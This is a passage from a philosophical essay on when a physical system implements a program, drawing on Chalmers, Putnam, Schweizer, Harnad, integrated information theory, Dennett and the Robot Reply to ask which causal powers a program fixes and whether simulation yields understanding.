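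Chalmers's example has 1,000 components with ten possible values each. It therefore has 10^1000 possible states and at least 10^1000 constraints on which state follows which, each allowing only one of at least 10^1000 possible successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy every constraint at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

That figure is the chance for one labelling chosen in advance, while Putnam chose his labels after seeing what the rock did. But this makes little difference if the system has exactly 1,000 parts with ten positions each, because we could relabel it in only about 10^9127 ways, a negligible number beside (10^1000)^(10^1000). Chalmers admits that nobody can prove a wall doesn't satisfy the constraints, since for all we know every proton has an infinitely rich internal structure, but he sees no reason to suppose that it does.

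This result depends on the separate regions. Without them, we could say that the first component "has the value 1" whenever the whole system is in one of a certain set of overall states, and do the same for the other components. Anything that implemented the corresponding unstructured automaton would then also implement the structured one, and the list of inputs would again be enough. But requiring a separate region for each component may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves an item of data around and uses a pointer to keep track of it, so no fixed region corresponds to that item. Chalmers suggests either a looser test of independence or a two-stage definition. Under the two-stage definition, the computer would implement a more complicated automaton that has pointers among its components, and that automaton would be related to the original one purely mathematically.

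### Which groupings are allowed

Each switch in the example had two physical states. Real switches have a vast number, and Chalmers's definition lets us group each part's states however we like. So Putnam's trick might still work inside the parts.

Extra states do not automatically help a system count as running a program. Suppose each of the system's three parts has ten positions, which we may divide into two groups however we please. There are 1,022 ways to do this for each part, and over a billion for all three. But a grouping must give the result the program requires for all 1,000 combinations of positions. If the transitions were random and the groups equal in size, the chance that a given grouping would fit the program's transition table would be about one in 10^903, so even with a billion groupings to try, we would almost certainly find none that fit.

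A more promising candidate is a system that never reaches the same state by two different routes. The list of inputs worked because each list has only one possible history, so we can assign it to a group without contradicting an assignment we made for another history. Chalmers first tried to extend this method to three components by having each part keep its own list. This fails because the next value of the first component may depend on the second and third, and the first part's list contains no information about them. He then had every part copy all three lists at every step and add the new input. The system then satisfies any three-component table.

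But each list at least triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10^47 times its original length, and the system soon becomes larger than the known universe. With more components, it grows even faster. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system is likely to implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton this way.

Whether the merely possible cases matter depends on what the thesis of strong AI is. Searle understood it as the thesis that anything running the right program *must* have a mind, and Melnyk took this to cover every possible world. If so, the exploding system either has a mind or is a counterexample. If the thesis is only that anything running the right program has a mind under the actual laws of nature, a system that is impossible under those laws cannot refute it.

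Chalmers would rather exclude the exploding system. He suggests requiring that a single uniform mechanism lie behind each transition in the table, or that each state be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details for later. The first suggestion comes close to requiring that the groups of physical states be natural ones, an idea he had declined to rely on against Putnam. So his critics seem to have a fair point that a complete definition needs some restriction on how we may group those states. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarizes the charge he discussed and extended in 2009, that the functional descriptions functionalists rely on either apply trivially to any complex system or merely describe behaviour. The list of inputs illustrates the second problem. Combinatorial-state automata are supposed to avoid both problems, and they may well do so for physically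 possible systems, but the definition alone does not guarantee it.

One could stop looking for a complete definition. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realization as a primitive concept, on the grounds that most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge, resist definition in other terms. We could then say that the exploding system is not an implementation even if we could not state exactly what it lacks. This is reasonable up to a point, since we recognize causes without an agreed definition of causation. But it is unlikely to persuade Searle, who doubted that there was any objective relation to recognize.

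### Whether unused possibilities matter

Schweizer thinks Chalmers's definition excludes too much. When someone works through a Turing machine's table with pencil and paper, drawing the tape at each step, each new drawing results from the person's understanding of the rules and decision to follow them, not from the previous drawing. Yet this is a paradigm case of running a program, and so is the Chinese Room. Chalmers would reply that the person is part of the mechanism. The later marks do depend counterfactually on the earlier ones, because a conscientious person would have written something different if the earlier marks had been different, and we can rely on that conscientiousness without knowing its physics.

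Schweizer also imagines that Searle tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads, and that it happens to land heads every time. According to Schweizer, Searle has implemented the program. On Chalmers's definition he has not, because the steps did not follow one another reliably. Schweizer himself distinguishes between performing a computation, which is a series of events that occurs once, and instantiating a complete computational formalism, which involves counterfactuals. Searle has performed the computation. But we can't learn what the room can do from a lucky series of tosses, so if we want to know which causal powers a program requires, we should ask about the whole formalism.

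He also objects that no physical device supports all the counterfactuals. A pocket calculator that accepts six digits cannot add a million to a million, and no machine could handle every input that an abstract Turing machine can. He infers that implementation is a matter of degree and that where we draw the line depends on our purposes.

The size limit is not a serious difficulty, because the calculator completely implements a finite automaton that adds numbers of up to six digits, even though it only approximates one that adds numbers of any length. Reliability is a harder problem, because every real device sometimes fails and Chalmers's term "reliably" sets no maximum failure rate. The term is therefore vague, but this does not make implementation depend on an observer, just as the vagueness of "bald" does not make whether someone is bald depend on how others interpret them.

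In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues for a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. The trace is the series of states that the automaton actually goes through. This result would trouble a functionalist if minds depended only on the trace. According to Schweizer, Bishop thinks conscious experience does depend only on the trace, because experiences are actual events, and states that a system never enters cannot affect them. Tim Maudlin raised a similar difficulty in 1989. If someone blocks a connection in an inactive part of the system, some counterfactuals about what the system would do become false, but it is hard to believe that its experience would change or vanish as a result.

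This argument is much less convincing when applied to understanding. Schweizer accepts it for consciousness but not for belief. Someone who believes that snow is white must be disposed to answer "no" if asked whether it is green. Understanding Chinese seems to resemble belief. A person who produced one correct Chinese sentence by luck, and would have produced the same sentence in reply to any question, would not understand it. So even apart from the need to deny that rocks run programs, there is a reason to consider how a system would have responded to other inputs when asking whether it understands. That reason would not settle the matter if understanding required consciousness, as Searle came to believe.

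### AND or OR

Even a clear case of implementation leaves something undecided. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. Take one that gives a high output only when both of its inputs are high:

| First input | Second input | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
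| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Switching the labels changes neither the gate nor any counterfactual about its voltages. Schweizer infers that the causal and counterfactual facts do not determine which function the gate computes, and that computation therefore depends on an observer.

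Schweizer reports the philosopher Ned Block's point that relabelling has limits. It cannot turn an OR gate into an exclusive OR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, because relabelling never changes how a gate divides the four possible input combinations. An OR gate treats one combination differently from the other three, whereas exclusive OR divides them two and two. Even if we choose the labels for each input and the output separately, the OR gate can compute only 8 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs.

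On Chalmers's definition, the gate implements both the automaton for AND and the automaton for OR, because each is the other with its 0s and 1s exchanged, so they require the same pattern of causes. Schweizer argues that whether something is a kidney is an objective matter because biological functions consist of causes and effects, while the inputs to a computation are symbols that someone has to interpret. But in Chalmers's definition, "0" and "1" are only names for whatever plays a certain part in the pattern, and whether anything in the gate plays that part is also an objective matter. The observer only chooses which of two correct descriptions to use.

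If strong AI held that a mind depends on computing AND rather than OR, the indeterminacy would refute it, because nothing about the machine would determine whether it had the mind. An advocate should instead hold that the mind depends on the causal pattern, which relabelling does not change.

A harder case comes from grouping voltages rather than renaming them. Imagine a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count both high and medium as 1, it computes OR. High counts as 1 in both cases, so we have not just swapped 0 and 1. But not every grouping works. If we grouped high with low and left medium by itself, two low inputs would count the same as one low and one high. Yet the first pair gives a low output and the second gives a medium one, and those outputs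 would count as different.

Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even theories that avoid Putnam's universal result leave it possible under the laws of nature for one system to implement several different complex automata at once. He regards this as a threat to the thesis that the right computation is enough for a mind, because one object might then have to possess different minds.

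Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two AI programs at once might have two minds, and he suggests attributing each mind to the pairing of the system with an automaton rather than to the system alone. This is easy to accept when the programs occupy different parts of the memory. In the three-level gate, however, the same wires carry out both computations, and only the grouping of the voltages differs. If two automata of the relevant kind could share a machine in that way, an advocate of strong AI would have to accept two minds in the same physical parts or explain why only one of the groupings counts.

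## Which causal powers a program fixes and which it leaves open

If a machine plainly runs a certain program, without our having to group its states in strange ways, then we know some of what it can do, but not all. A turnstile is a simple example of what a program fixes and what it leaves open.

### A turnstile built three ways

The turnstile starts locked. A coin unlocks it, and it locks again when somebody pushes through:

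| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | coin | Unlocked | none |
| Locked | push | Locked | refuse |
| Unlocked | coin | Unlocked | none |
| Unlocked | push | Locked | admit |

One version is made of steel. A falling coin lifts a catch, and the next push turns the arm, which drops the catch again. Another is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, with a button for each input and a lamp that flashes green for "admit" and red for "refuse". The third is a clerk at a desk. Colleagues hand him notes that read "coin" or "push", and he keeps track with a card that has "locked" on one side and "unlocked" on the other. After each push he writes "admit" or "refuse" on a slip of paper.

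The steel turnstile, the lamp and the clerk all follow every row of the table, and would have done so if the coins and pushes had come in a different order. In each of them, the response to a push depends on whether a coin has arrived since the last person went through. But only the steel turnstile physically stops a person. Anyone can walk past the lamp, or past the clerk unless he gets up to block the way.

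We can sort the powers of the three turnstiles accordingly:

| Fixed by the table | Fixed once we specify the inputs and outputs physically | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Staying unlocked until a push arrives | Detecting a metal disc of a certain size | What the parts are made of |
| Changing state when a coin arrives, if locked | Holding back an adult who leans on the arm | How much energy each step takes |
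| Responding differently to a push depending on the state | Turning far enough to let one person through | How fast it works, and its heat, noise and rust |

The powers in the first column are what Searle called the power to produce the next stage of the formalism, and a brick lacks them.

If we specify the inputs and outputs physically, the lamp is no longer enough, and the microcontroller needs a coin sensor and a motorized arm. It then stops people as well as the steel turnstile does. But the specification still doesn't fix what happens between input and output, so a strong guard with a good memory would also satisfy it.

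Every version must use some energy and take some time, so for these two items the third column leaves open only the amount. We can move an item out of this column by writing it into the specification. Engineers often do this with speed, for instance by requiring a gate to unlock within half a second. We could also specify steel, but then we would have a blueprint for a machine, which is more than a program.

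### Causal topology

The three turnstiles share what Chalmers calls a causal topology, which is the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, apart from what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. He compares it to the topology of a network, which stays the same however we stretch the diagram, except that causal topology concerns how things change. A combinatorial-state automaton makes the idea precise, because its table specifies exactly this kind of pattern.

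A property is an organizational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the system's causal topology. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a connection with a different kind that preserves the same dependencies. Chalmers gives the example of replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

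Most properties do not survive all these changes. An aeroplane on the ground may have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying, because flying depends on height. Digestion depends on chemistry, so if we gradually replaced the parts involved with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the resulting system would break down no food. Being a tube of toothpaste depends on both shape and contents, so a tube stops being one if we mould it into a sphere or fill it with peanut butter.

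Keeping track of whether someone has paid is an organizational invariant of the turnstile, but barring the way is not. Unlike being toothpaste, barring the way doesn't require a particular material, since a turnstile made of brass or oak could do it. It depends on what the thing does to bodies, which puts it in the middle column. Pumping blood belongs there too, because an artificial heart does it without any of the material of a natural one, but a program that models a heart does not.

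Causal topology also depends on the level of detail we consider. The three turnstiles match if we look only at their two states, inputs and outputs. But they differ inside, where one has a catch and a spring, another has thousands of transistors, and the third has a human being. Chalmers accepts that any system has a causal topology at several levels. For a mind, he says, the relevant level is one fine enough to determine what causes its behaviour, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or higher. His claim that most mental properties are organizational invariants at that level needs a separate argument.

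### The simulated storm

Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, and asked why a computer simulation of understanding should understand anything. Tononi and Koch illustrate their theory of consciousness with a similar example. According to *Consciousness* (2014), a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer.

Chalmers replies that whether a computer model reproduces a property or merely simulates it depends on whether the property is an organizational invariant, meaning one that depends only on a system's causal topology, the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. Being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant, because a hurricane must involve wind and air. If understanding is one, a model with the right causal topology will understand. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, because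 adding requires only that outputs depend on inputs in the right way.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish several relations that can all be called "simulation." One system externally simulates another if an observer interprets its states as representing the other's. An animated film of a turnstile does this, though no coin could change how the film continues. Implementing a computation takes more, and they define it much as Chalmers does. A system intrinsically realizes a computation if it implements the computation and the distinctions among its states affect its own behavior, rather than being groupings that an observer imposes. The microcontroller intrinsically realizes the turnstile's table. A second steel turnstile duplicates the first because it reproduces the relevant physical make-up as well as the organization.

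A weather model differs from the film because its value for pressure at one point really does affect its value for wind at the next. The storm objection is persuasive if we overlook this difference and think of a simulation as something like the film. The model is dry because wetness requires water, however good the model's causal structure is. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify a structure on which consciousness depends and which the simulation fails to realize. This seems the right demand for understanding as well as for consciousness. But they do not claim to have shown that any simulation is conscious, and the calculator example does not show it either. The example shows only that calling something a simulation does not tell us whether a property has been lost.

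### Water pipes

Searle discussed a simulation that copies the brain's organization much more closely than Schank's program did. According to what he called the Brain Simulator Reply, a program might simulate the sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker who is reading stories and answering questions. At the level of the synapses, the junctions between neurons, the program would be no different from the speaker's brain. On this view, if we deny that the machine understands, we must also deny that the speaker does.

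Searle answered by replacing the machine with a man and a system of water pipes. When the man receives Chinese characters, he follows a program written in English that tells him which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and turning the right valves produces the right answer in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to suppose that the two together do. He added that the man could memorize the whole system and do the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the wrong things about the brain, because it reproduces the formal structure of the sequence of firings but not the brain's causal properties, meaning its ability to produce intentional states.

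"Formal structure" could mean only a sequence of events or also the pattern of causes behind it. The pipes and the man share both with the speaker's brain, since different characters would have led the man to open different valves, and the answers would have changed accordingly. If they reproduced only the sequence, like the film of the turnstile, everyone would agree that this was not enough. They lack the brain's chemistry, and Searle is entitled to say that the chemistry matters. But the example does not establish this, because anyone who thinks the pattern is sufficient will say that the whole system understands Chinese.

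In Searle's plumbing, the man opens and closes the valves by following his book, whereas in a brain one neuron acts directly on the next. We could replace the man with valves that respond to the pressure in neighbouring pipes. The parts would then affect one another directly, as neurons do, though Searle would presumably be no more inclined to credit the system with understanding. Whether direct interaction makes any difference is also a question about ordinary computers, because their processors, like the man, do the work of many connections.

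### Harnad's planets and hearts

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a version of the storm objection in 1989, and Chalmers named him along with Searle when replying to it. When that reply was finally published, Harnad argued in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) that it confuses two ways of having a causal structure.

A computer that simulates the solar system has a causal structure, since it is a physical object with its own differential equations. But this is the structure of hardware executing an algorithm, and however accurate the simulation is, nothing in the computer orbits or exerts the planets' gravitational pull. The simulation mirrors the planets only "formally", which for Harnad means that we can systematically interpret its symbols as having counterparts among the planets. The equation x² + y² = r² similarly captures the structure of a circle without being round.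 A synthetic heart can pump blood because it physically has the relevant causal properties, whereas a computational heart only manipulates symbols that we can interpret as blood being pumped.

According to Harnad, people think minds are different because we can see that simulated planets do not move, but only the thinker can observe whether any thinking is going on. By "thinking", or cognition, he means an activity that feels like something to do. He suggests that thinking, like heating a house, may require *some* physical property that computation does not guarantee, a view he calls "dynamism". He does not claim the stronger view, which he calls "neuralism", that thinking requires the brain's own chemistry.

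He is right that something can share a thing's pattern of causes without being that kind of thing, but Chalmers agrees, and says so about flying and digestion. The comparison with the circle is misleading because the equation has no states and nothing happens in it. In the simulation, the number that stands for the Earth's position would have been different if the number that stands for the Sun's mass had been larger. We need an interpretation to know that these numbers concern the Earth and the Sun, but the first depends on the second without one. So the mirroring is not only a matter of how we read the symbols.

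The remaining disagreement is about whether feeling is like adding or like heating. Chalmers imagines switching a circuit in someone's brain back and forth with a silicon copy that has the same causal organization. He argues that if experience depended on the material, the person's experiences would change without the person being able to notice, which he finds incredible. Harnad objects that the setup guarantees this result. If the two circuits must produce exactly the same behaviour, the person will say "nothing has changed" even if the experience disappears. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the absence of a report as proof that experience stayed the same. But it gives no reason to think that experience would change, and Harnad says only that the possibility remains.

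Harnad's position also gives Searle only limited support. Harnad thinks that a robot able to do, for a lifetime, everything we can do would probably need physical processes as well as computation. But he expects these to be in its sensory and motor surfaces and in internal processes that preserve the shape of what they represent. He calls the physical properties of the hardware that runs the computations irrelevant. So the powers he would add to such a robot come largely from the middle column of the turnstile table. If feeling is not necessary for understanding, his main argument against Chalmers does not apply to understanding.

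### One circuit doing the work of many

In his reply to the storm objection, Chalmers assumes that a computer simulating a brain can share the brain's causal topology. It isn't obvious that an ordinary computer can. A brain has billions of neurons working at once, while a simple processor fetches one item from memory, operates on it, stores the result and goes on to the next.

A network of two lamps is enough to show the difficulty. Once a second, each lamp takes on whatever state the other one had. If A is on and B is off, then a second later A is off and B is on. Now let a processor with only one copying circuit simulate the lamps, using a memory cell for each, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If it copies B into A and then A into B, it gets the wrong result, because by the second step A has already changed. It needs a spare cell:

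| | Cell A | Cell B | Spare cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | – |
| Copy A into the spare cell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy B into A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the spare cell into B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we look only at the start and end of each round, the cells depend on one another just as the lamps do. If A had been 0 at the start, B would have been 0 at the end. This dependence is causal and holds for all four combinations of values.

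Within a round, the cells no longer resemble the lamps. After the third line of the table both cells are at 0, although the lamps are never both off. Changing cell A between the first and second copies has no effect, because the processor is about to overwrite it. Changing the spare cell does affect B, but there is no spare lamp. A fault in the copying circuit disrupts both connections at once, whereas each lamp has its own connection.

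Chalmers clearly wants to say that the processor shares the lamps' causal topology. He imagines replacing the neurons in a brain with demons that do the same causal work, then repeatedly replacing two neighbouring demons with one that does the work of both, until a single demon maintains the whole organization among marks on paper. He calls this demon a "causal facilitator" because it ensures that the states bear the right relations to one another. The copying circuit does the same for the cells. Causal topology does not depend on how connections work, so it should not matter that two connections share a circuit.

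But Chalmers's definition of implementation does not quite give this result. It requires that whenever the parts are in a state that maps to a state of the automaton, they go to the next state in the automaton's table. When both cells are at 0 in the middle of a round, the table for the lamps requires them to stay there, and they don't. So we have to say that these values do not count until the round is finished. Chalmers lets us leave some states unmapped if the system cannot reach them, but the processor reaches this one in every round. He could handle this as he proposed to handle virtual memory, by saying that the processor implements a more complicated automaton, with a spare cell and a step counter, from which we can derive the simpler one mathematically.

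This amendment is reasonable, but it means that running a program for a network guarantees the network's pattern of dependence only at one level of detail and leaves open how that dependence comes about. Kanai and Ma's account has a similar gap. They require a system to respond in the right way when we intervene on its internal parts as well as its inputs, and the two cells pass this test at the start of each round. But whether an intervention halfway through a round is relevant depends on which internal organization consciousness requires, a question they leave to theories of consciousness.

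### A computer made of 117 logic gates

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a definite answer. It holds that a system's experience corresponds to the structure of causes and effects among its physical parts. To apply the theory, one lists the parts, such as neurons or logic gates, and works out how likely each present state is to lead to each possible next state. One then calculates how much of the system's power over its own states would be lost if it were cut in two at the place where the cut matters least. This quantity is called φ (phi). If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system counts as a collection of separate things. This happens, for example, when one part acts on the rest but nothing acts back on it. If φ is above zero and greater than that of any overlapping system, the theory treats the system as a single entity and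 derives the character of its experience from what each group of parts causes.

In 2014 the theory's proponents only suspected that computers would do badly by this measure. They wrote in *Consciousness* that the physical computer is as real as a brain, whatever it simulates, but would probably break down into many tiny entities because each element in a digital circuit has few connections. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* by analysing pairs of small systems made of on-off units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its program in memory, simulated the other system with full functional equivalence.

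*Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies the theory to free will, compares a simulated system with the computer simulating it. The simulated system had four logic gates and formed a single entity with φ above zero. The computer had 117 gates, and as a whole its φ was zero. Some of its parts, such as its memory registers and clock, had φ above zero, but their causal structures were trivial and would have been the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences.

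This is good evidence that a program leaves much of a machine's causal structure open, and one can accept it without accepting any of the theory's claims about consciousness. But it is less clear that the computer lacks the causal topology of the four gates. If it stores their simulated states in four separate memory cells, those cells depend on one another, from one completed update to the next, just as P, Q, R and S do. This dependence does not count under the theory, because the analysis also includes all the machinery through which the dependence runs. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), causal power in the theory's sense depends on the physical connections, regardless of what can run "virtually" at a higher level, and even inactive elements count.

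Chalmers can more easily accommodate another of the theory's examples. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that respond to inputs in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but have different causal structures. The first has a total of 21.01 on the theory's scale for the richness of such structures, and the second has less, although φ is the same for both. These networks are equivalent only if we treat each overall state as a single item. Chalmers had already rejected finite-state automata as a basis for a theory of mind because they treat states this way, and his combinatorial-state automata would distinguish networks whose parts affect one another differently.

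Integrated information theory is closer to Chalmers than to Searle. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Consciousness would then be a sort of organizational invariant, provided the physical units themselves had the organization. Integrated information theorists hold something very like the view that consciousness depends on a causal organization that a program does not guarantee. None of the writers compared at the beginning held that view about understanding.

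Part of the case in *Only what exists can cause* is a distinction between predicting and causing. In its example, two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment. The fall of one domino predicts the fall of the next in both rows, but causes it only in its own. This is correct, but it does not apply to the simulated gates. If we changed the cell for P at the start of an update, the cells that depend on it would come out differently, whereas knocking a domino out of one row would do nothing to the other.

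*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticizes the theory as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it denies consciousness to a conventional computer, even one that perfectly simulates a human brain. Adrien Doerig and others later raised an objection they called the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that gives the same outputs. Under the theory, the first may be conscious and the second cannot be. Both would give the same reports in any experiment, so it is hard to see how an experiment that relies on reports could support the theory.

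*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the theory against this objection. It argues that we have reason to trust reports from healthy adult humans, because we know from our own case that such reports go with experience, and that we would have no such reason to trust the substituted network. This seems right, but it explains only why we need not believe the network's reports, not why we should think the network has no experience. That conclusion depends on the theory itself, so the result for the 117 gates is only as well supported as the theory's starting assumptions.

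Even if the theory is correct, it concerns experience, so it counts against a computer's understanding Chinese only if understanding requires experience.

### Whether speed matters

The turnstile's table also leaves speed open. A clerk who takes an hour to write "admit" has followed the table perfectly, although the answer probably comes too late to be useful to the person who paid. Dennett emphasized this in *Fast Thinking*.

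Dennett agreed with Searle that the brain's causal powers matter, but disagreed about what they are. He took them to be nothing more than powers to control a body by producing suitable behaviour in response to its surroundings. Programming a machine gives it such powers because it changes what each of the machine's states will lead to under various conditions. Searle allowed that a computer might control a body just as a brain does and still lack understanding, so for him the power needed for understanding makes no difference to behaviour.

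But control has to be fast enough. According to Dennett, speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He illustrated the point with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. The connections in a flat brain could not cross, but John von Neumann had shown that a two-dimensional world could still contain a machine able to compute anything computable. The lack of crossings would instead limit the brain's speed, since signals would have to wait or go round one another.

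Dennett then suggested why only organic brains might be fast enough. A neuron's output might depend on information processing by molecules inside it. An electronic model would then have to keep up with those molecules, and it might be too slow because its components are much larger than molecules, even though its signals travel faster than a neuron's. In that case, only a brain could run the right program at the right speed. Searle would then be right that ordinary computers will not have minds, but for a reason he would reject. The brain's chemistry would matter only because it is fast, and anything else that was equally fast would also work.

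Dennett's conjecture was about engineering, and computers have since done better than it might suggest. Language models answer questions in Chinese faster than most people can type them. But they are not running the program of a human brain, and holding a written conversation is a much smaller task than controlling a body, so the conjecture may still be true of what Dennett had in mind.

The man with the water pipes would work far more slowly than the brain he is simulating. A human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion synapses. If each passed one signal a second, and the man took a second over each valve, he would need about three million years to reproduce one second of the Chinese speaker's brain activity. Perhaps this explains some of our reluctance to credit his pipes with understanding. We imagine him turning a few taps for an afternoon, and nothing he could do in that time would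 amount to a thought.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin concluded in a 1989 paper that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thought or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's argument is about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

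Maudlin seems to be right that speed doesn't matter for understanding, and Dennett that it matters for intelligence in a dangerous world. A slow reader may understand a letter as well as a fast one, but a driver who reacts too slowly will hit a tree. The two claims are compatible because the speed needed depends on the surroundings. If everything around the man with the pipes, including the people asking the questions, slowed down by the same factor as he did, his answers would arrive on time.

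## Meaning and physical interaction with the world

A turnstile that accepts coins and stops people does more than one that only passes signals. Many of Searle's critics have thought that the Chinese Room lacks this kind of physical interaction with the world, and that a program running in a body could understand what the same program in a room could not.

### The Robot Reply

In Searle's example, the man in the room does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or because they can relate what they have heard about hamburgers to things they have seen and eaten. The Robot Reply therefore puts the computer in a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it can learn about hamburgers as a child does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett, Fodor and Harnad among those who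 have endorsed some version of this reply. They can agree with Searle that a computer confined to a room does not know what words mean.

The reply fitted a wider shift in philosophy toward externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends on the speaker's connections to the outside world. In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that generated a virtual world. He argued that the brain could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, even if it thought in something that sounded like English. It had never had contact with brains or vats, so its words "brain" and "vat" did not refer to them. Searle resisted externalism and continued to think of meaning as subjective.

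One of Searle's two objections to the Robot Reply was that it tacitly gives up strong AI. Tim Crane, who came round to a version of the reply in 1991, accepted this. He thought that meaning might begin to arise if the outside world affected the room, but he added that this "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

Searle also argued that the cameras would not help. Suppose a ticker tape in the room prints binary digits, and the man's rule books tell him how to use them along with the Chinese characters. He does not know that the digits come from a video camera. He has more work to do, but he is no closer to knowing what the word for "hamburger" means.

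Fodor replied in 1980 that this shows only that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, not that every connection would be. That is correct, but Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right, so he could not explain why the man made this one wrong. By 1991 he had a different answer, that a program is genuinely running only if each symbol directly causes its effect, with nobody in between. Searle in the room would then not be running the brain's program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. He seems to have the better of the exchange, because if running a program requires only that states reliably lead to one another, a man who carefully follows the rules can link them as well as a wire can.

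### Where the input begins

Whether Searle's objections succeed depends on where a program's inputs begin. Suppose that a robot has to fetch hamburgers. Its program could specify the input in any of these ways:

| Input | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| A pattern of digits on a cable | A camera, a recording or a patient typist |
| A pattern of light on a lens | A hamburger or a good photograph of one |
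| A hamburger in front of the robot | Only a hamburger |

If the input is a pattern of digits, Searle is right that the robot reply makes a concession. The camera is then not part of the program, and the man with the ticker tape can run everything the robot's computer runs.

If a program's specification says that its input is a pattern of light, then requiring a camera adds nothing beyond the program. Chalmers allows for this, remarking that it is generally useful to restrict which physical inputs and outputs may count as the automaton's. Searle's 1990 definition also allows for it, since it refers to running the right program with the right inputs and outputs. But this makes strong AI a more modest doctrine, because a desktop computer that conversed perfectly in typed Chinese would not be running a program of this kind. Schank's program was not of this kind either, since it had no means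 of detecting a restaurant.

Searle's ticker tape example also becomes less persuasive, because the man receives digits rather than light and so carries out only the middle part of the program. His ignorance does not show that something could run the whole program without understanding. Searle could repair the example by strapping the camera to the man's head and having him read the digits from a small display. The man and his equipment would then run the whole program, but he still would not know what the word for "hamburger" meant.

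This works only because the display keeps him from connecting the characters with what he sees. Crane thought that if the man memorized the rules and then spent time among Chinese people, he would soon realize what the symbols meant. He might, but he would be learning Chinese in the ordinary way, with his own eyes and intelligence, so we would learn nothing about the program from his success.

The encyclopedia suggests asking the robot, in Chinese, what it sees. The robot might answer "I see you!", while the man inside it, if asked in English, might complain of "these same four walls". This difference is a reason not to attribute the man's ignorance to the robot, but not yet a reason to think that the robot understands its answer.

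The last row of the table corresponds to Melnyk's proposal that a program may require causal connections to particular things outside the machine. A robot that had only ever seen photographs of those things would not be running such a program. But to write one, we would have to know which connections give a state its meaning.

### What makes a state about kiwis

Causal theories of content are attempts to answer that question. The encyclopedia divides them into two families and illustrates both with a system's concept of a kiwi.

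According to internalist theories, a state gets its meaning from its causal connections to other states of the same system. A state means "kiwi" because it is connected to states that mean "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored images of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" might in turn consist of a negation applied to "capable of airborne self-propulsion", and so on through a vast network that works as a kind of mental dictionary. Conceptual role semantics and Rapaport's syntactic semantics are both theories of this type.

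If such a theory is correct, two systems that run the same program must have the same contents, provided that the program specifies the separate states that play the roles and how those states affect one another. The table for a combinatorial-state automaton specifies both.

A pattern of connections may fit more than one subject, which is also a difficulty for Rapaport's theory. If a network records only that X is a kind of Y that lacks something most Y has, X could be the kiwi, a bird that cannot fly, or decaffeinated coffee. Adding connections to "nocturnal" and "long bill" would rule out coffee only if we already knew what those states meant, but on an internalist theory they too get their meaning from their places in the network. A very large network might fit only one subject, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

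Dretske, Fodor, Putnam and Ruth Millikan have developed externalist theories, which tie content to the things represented. Roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses a state to represent the presence of kiwis and kiwis are causally connected to that state in the right way. The state could belong to a brain, an electrical device or a hydraulic system.

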